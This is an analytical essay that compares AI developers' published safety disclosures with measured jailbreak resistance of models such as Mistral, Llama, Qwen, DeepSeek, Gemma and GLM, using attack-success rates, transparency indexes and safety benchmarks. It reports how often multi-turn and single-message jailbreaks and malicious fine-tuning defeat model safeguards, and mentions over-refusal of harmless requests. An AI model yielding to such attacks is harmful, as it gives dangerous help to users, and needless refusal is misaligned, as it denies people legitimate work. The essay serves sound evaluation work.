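Mistral 7B's age does little to explain its weak resistance to jailbreaks. Meta released Llama 2 two months earlier, yet Llama 2 7B resisted nearly all the shared jailbreaks in HarmBench, most of which worked on Mistral 7B. Llama 2 7B was also the oldest model in the 2026 test that covered Qwen, and it still had the lowest attack success rate, at 13.5%. Llama 2 was notorious for refusing harmless requests, which accounts for some of that resistance, but its results still show that a developer could train a small model to withstand many jailbreaks in 2023.

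The case against Mistral Large 2 is weaker because there is no comparison with a model of similar size from the same month. But Llama 3.3 came out five months later and did almost as badly in Cisco's test, so a few months' delay would probably not have helped Mistral much unless it had also changed its training.

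## Whether disclosed safety work matches measured behaviour

Developers' disclosures about their safety work are evidence of effort that doesn't depend on attacking the model, but they match the test results only loosely. Mistral has disclosed little and its models usually do badly, but Alibaba and Z.ai have also disclosed little about models that did well. Google has disclosed much more, and its results are mixed.

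### Cisco's claim about Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral

Chang and colleagues said the technical reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not acknowledge safety or security, but they credited Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft with reporting steps to make malicious fine-tuning (further training that removes a model's safeguards) less likely.

A developer can test a model carefully for harmful answers and never mention fine-tuning, so the two are separate standards. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) reported safety benchmark results for GLM-4.5 and admitted "room for improvement" in some categories, but Cisco put it in neither group.

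The claim is too strong for Mistral. Cisco itself quotes Mistral's notice that Large 2 has no moderation mechanisms, so Mistral did acknowledge a safety limitation, though not any safety work.

Cisco tested DeepSeek V3.1, released in August 2025, but cited the 2024 technical report on V3. DeepSeek has written more about safety since that report. Its 2025 paper on R1, a version of which appeared in *Nature*, compares R1's safety with that of competing models and describes a filter on DeepSeek's own service. The paper covers a different model, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek did to make V3.1 safer.

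Cisco's description seems to fit Alibaba's report on Qwen3 better, though Alibaba has also published guard models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, later graded nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index's reviewers praised Alibaba for "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity", meaning a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions.

### Testing the split

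The four developers that reported steps against malicious fine-tuning had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 51.7% in Cisco's conversations. The other three averaged 86.2%. On single messages the averages were 11.2% and 17.6%.

With only seven models, one can count how often a random split would look this good. From lowest to highest ASR in conversations, the order is Gemma, gpt-oss, Phi-4, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, Mistral. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral have ranks 4, 5 and 7, which add up to 16. There are 35 ways to pick three ranks out of seven, and four of them add up to 16 or more (3+6+7, 4+5+7, 4+6+7 and 5+6+7). So

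p = 4 / 35 ≈ 0.11.

A random split would therefore do at least this well about one time in nine. Counting Zhipu among the developers that discussed safety gives a probability of 4 / 56 ≈ 0.07, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Llama is the clear exception. The two groups would separate completely without it, but excluding it after seeing the results would bias the comparison.

Model size fits the split as well as the attack results do. Ranking the seven models by active parameters again puts those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral at ranks 4, 5 and 7, and the test gives the same p-value.

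There is also no strong reason to expect that Meta's steps against fine-tuning would have helped in this test, since Cisco's attackers only sent prompts. It is unclear how much Meta's steps achieved even against fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute lists Llama 4 Maverick, from the next generation of Llama models, as having no tamper-resistant safeguards.

OpenAI's disclosure is specific enough to compare with Cisco's results. Its model card gives gpt-oss-20b scores of 0.960 to 0.982 on jailbreak tests, which implies a failure rate of about 2–4%. Chang and colleagues describe Cisco's results as closely aligned with these scores. The attack success rate Cisco measured for single messages, 6.35%, is fairly close, but the rate in conversations was 39.66%, about ten times the highest failure rate implied by OpenAI's scores. Even when a developer reports its own tests accurately, readers can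 be left with little idea of how the model handles attacks the developer didn't try.

### Disclosures about the 2026 models

For the *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded companies from A to F in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The Risk Assessment grade covers how a company tested its flagship model for dangerous abilities. The Information Sharing grade covers how openly the company describes its models and risks.

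The table lists those grades beside scores from two Stanford University benchmarks, on which 1 is the safest score. HELM Safety averages five tests, including jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and over-refusal. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break government rules or company policies.

| Developer | Dangerous-ability tests disclosed | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench |
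| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Yes, with methods | C+ | B- | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Meta | Yes, with methods | D+ | D+ | not available | not available |
| Z.ai | A cyber ability score only | F | D | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alibaba | None found | F | D | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek | None found | F | D- | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | None found | F | D- | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral models in the table are open-weight, while the Google, Meta and Alibaba models are closed. The index therefore covers Google's disclosures about Gemini 3.1 Pro but not about Gemma. The benchmark results for Alibaba and Z.ai also come from slightly newer models than the ones whose documents the institute examined.

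Google described how it tested Gemini in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and other areas, and had outsiders test it too. It changed the model after the final round of tests, but explained the changes. Google concluded that Gemini did not give serious help with weapons of mass destruction.

Meta reported that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, met the company's own threshold for "high" risk in chemistry and biology. Meta judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Google and Meta pay outsiders who report certain flaws in their AI systems. The institute found no public programme of this kind at Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai.

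Companies that shared more information tended to have safer models, but the link is weak. Across the eight companies with benchmark scores (these five, plus Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI), the Information Sharing grade has a rank correlation of about 0.68 with HELM Safety and 0.38 with AIR-Bench. Neither correlation is statistically significant, which would require about 0.74 with eight companies.

Some of the benchmark averages are also odd. Gemini scored zero on BBQ, the part of HELM Safety that tests for social bias, which counts only answers that match the expected text exactly. It probably answered in the wrong format. Its average of 0.87 leaves this zero out, since with all five tests included it would be

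(0.87 + 0.93 + 0.00 + 0.94 + 0.75) / 5 ≈ 0.70.

Mistral's model scored 0.14 on BBQ, and its average includes that result. Without BBQ, Mistral's average rises from 0.67 to about 0.80 and Z.ai's falls from 0.81 to about 0.77, which puts Mistral ahead. But Mistral still has the lowest score of the eight on AIR-Bench and on HELM's jailbreak test, where it scored 0.47. Google's AIR-Bench average must also be wrong, because it is lower than all four of the category scores used to calculate it.

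### How far the safety grades repeat the benchmarks

Mistral came last in the *AI Safety Index* overall, and its older models came last in several jailbreak tests. These findings are not fully independent. For the index's Current Harms domain, the reviewers considered HELM Safety, AIR-Bench and two other sets of benchmarks. HELM Safety includes HarmBench, the source of the requests that Cisco used to test DeepSeek R1 and that Mazeika and colleagues used to test Mistral 7B.

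The overlap is limited, though. Current Harms is one of six equally weighted domains, and only four of its nine indicators are benchmarks. The other indicators cover topics such as privacy, safety incidents and military use. Meta had no benchmark scores for Muse Spark, so its D- for Current Harms must rest on other evidence. One reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

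The benchmarks may still have determined which company came last. DeepSeek received a D- in Current Harms and Mistral an F, but their letter grades in the other five domains were identical, with four Fs and a D- for Information Sharing. Google and Meta would rank above Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral even without Current Harms.

Comparing a company's overall grade with its models' test results would be partly circular because the grade uses benchmark results. The Risk Assessment and Information Sharing grades are better for this comparison because they don't use the benchmarks, although reviewers who had seen a company's poor scores may have graded it more harshly in these areas too.

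### Stanford's transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this circularity because it scores companies on what they disclose rather than on how their models behave, so a developer would get the same credit for publishing poor safety results as for publishing good ones.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information, with a point for each kind the company disclosed. Only ten of the 100 concern the model's risks and the measures against them. These include whether the developer tested for risks before release, whether it published the prompts so that others could repeat the tests, and whether it measured the effect of its safety training. Many of the rest, such as those on training data, energy use and customers, have little to do with harmful requests.

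The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives the exact scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba. The scores below for Meta and Mistral are estimates from the group averages that Wan and colleagues report. CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models and who prepared each company's report.

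| Developer | Model | Score | Change from 2024 | Who prepared the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | between 26 and 46 | −6 | Google |
| Meta | Llama 4 | about 32 | −29 | Meta |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 32 | not scored before | Stanford's team |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | not scored before | Stanford's team |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | about 17 | −37 | Stanford's team |

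DeepSeek and Meta scored about the same, although Cisco had put them in opposite groups. The models differ, and the score covers far more than safety, but the result makes it harder to treat Meta as generally open and DeepSeek as generally secretive.

Mistral's sharp fall is weak evidence about its safety work, because both the reporting and the indicators changed. Mistral prepared its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter.

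In 2024 Mistral told the Foundation Model Transparency Index that it filtered harmful data out of its training text. Stanford CRFM's 2025 *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the company no credit for explaining how it acquires data and quotes its policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." These disclosures don't show how carefully Mistral filtered its data in either year, or whether its filtering changed.

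The scores also partly measure how much work companies put into reporting. Companies could respond to their initial scores, and their corrections and clarifications raised scores by an average of 9.7 points, more than the six-point gap between DeepSeek and Alibaba. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy. Microsoft also declined, and Zhipu AI didn't reply.

Stanford's researchers also used an AI agent to search for disclosures by companies that hadn't prepared a report. In the index's section on how models are used after release, the agent found additional information on 14 indicators for Alibaba and 12 for Mistral. If the researchers missed this much, someone who reads only a technical report will probably miss a lot too.

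Neither the transparency index nor the *AI Safety Index* scores Gemma, but *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, does. It scores the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act, for a maximum of 42 points. Two models from the Swiss AI project came first. The other eight in the top ten all scored 31 and came from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Cisco credited the same four developers, so its split seems to reflect a real difference in documentation.

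Models with the same documentation score behaved very differently in tests. Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B both scored 31, but the 3B model was far easier to jailbreak in the test by Jaiswal and colleagues. Gemma 3 27B also scored 31 and did badly on *TukaBench*'s English requests.

### Good results with little disclosure

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is the clearest case of a model doing better than its developer's disclosures suggest. NIST notes that Z.ai reported no benchmark results of its own for safeguards, resistance to hijacking or cyber ability, yet the model appeared to resist attacks better than competing Chinese open-weight models.

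Z.ai had probably done safety work that it left out of the release. It was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute credits it with building some safety research into its products. The reviewers still gave Z.ai an F for Risk Assessment because they could grade only the evidence available to them.

Over-caution may explain part of the result. An earlier version, GLM 5.1, had the highest AIR-Bench score of the eight companies' models but by far the lowest score on HELM's over-refusal test, at 0.46. But it also had the lowest score on a set of simple harmful requests, which over-caution can't explain.

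The institute found no tests for dangerous abilities in Alibaba's flagship, but the next version had the best HELM Safety score of the eight, including 0.99 on jailbreaks and 0.97 on over-refusal. Alibaba has one safety team that works on the Qwen models and another in its wider security department, so the scores may reflect safety work that it hasn't described in detail.

The scores may also reflect training on the test questions, since HarmBench and the over-refusal questions are public. The model was also closed, so filters on Alibaba's service could have helped. But newer open-weight Qwen models did well in other tests, including DiagSafe, where the testers used no filters.

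### Disclosure without refusals

A company can report a lot of testing even if its model refuses little, as Google's work on biological risk shows. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with virology questions, expert-written scenarios and outside reviewers. But on hazardous virology questions that experts thought a model should refuse, Gemini scored 99.5, the same as Alibaba's model. DeepSeek's and Mistral's models scored 100, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3. The institute calls this a refusal measure but counts lower scores as better, so the figures are presumably the percentage of questions each model answered.

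Google's tests may help to explain this. Google had concluded that Gemini couldn't give a would-be attacker enough help to reach the company's threshold for concern, so it had less reason to train the model to refuse. Measuring a danger and training a model to refuse are different kinds of safety work, and a company may do only one of them.

Mistral's child-safety commitments are a different kind of mismatch. In *Child abuse prevention*, Mistral AI promises to remove child abuse material from its training data, attack its own models to find weaknesses, add a child-safety section to its model cards, and publish progress reports. The page gives no results and still has a placeholder where it should link to a summary by Thorn, the non-profit behind the commitments. In Enkrypt AI's later test, Mistral's Pixtral models apparently gave harmful responses to more than half of the prompts about child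 exploitation.

### Why disclosure and effort can differ

Some companies disclose safety work because the law requires it. According to the Future of Life Institute, laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, though not all of these laws were in force by mid-2026. The institute found that China has binding national rules on privacy and on labelling AI-generated content, but none on testing for dangerous abilities. Google and Meta may therefore publish more than Alibaba and DeepSeek partly because of where they operate. This legal difference can't explain the split in Cisco's study, however, because California's law took effect only in January 2026.

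Companies also share some information privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly focus on disclosure "behind closed doors". A developer could give a regulator detailed test results and publish none of them. Others keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, as Mistral does with its training data. A company that filtered its training data very well might even have more reason to hide its method.

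Publicity has the opposite effect, because a company can overstate its safety work. One reviewer for the *AI Safety Index* complained of "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. The institute concludes that public commitments are an unreliable guide to practice, and gives Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as examples. It also admits that it often can't tell whether a company does little safety work or just doesn't report much of it.

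A disclosure is better evidence of effort if the company could hardly have written it without doing the work. Meta's report on Muse Spark meets this standard fairly well, because it describes tests on a version of the model without the usual refusals and includes a result that Meta would probably have preferred not to find. Cisco quoted Google's phrase about "rigorous safety protocols" for Gemma as a sign of Google's priorities, but the phrase does not meet the standard, because anyone could write it about any model.
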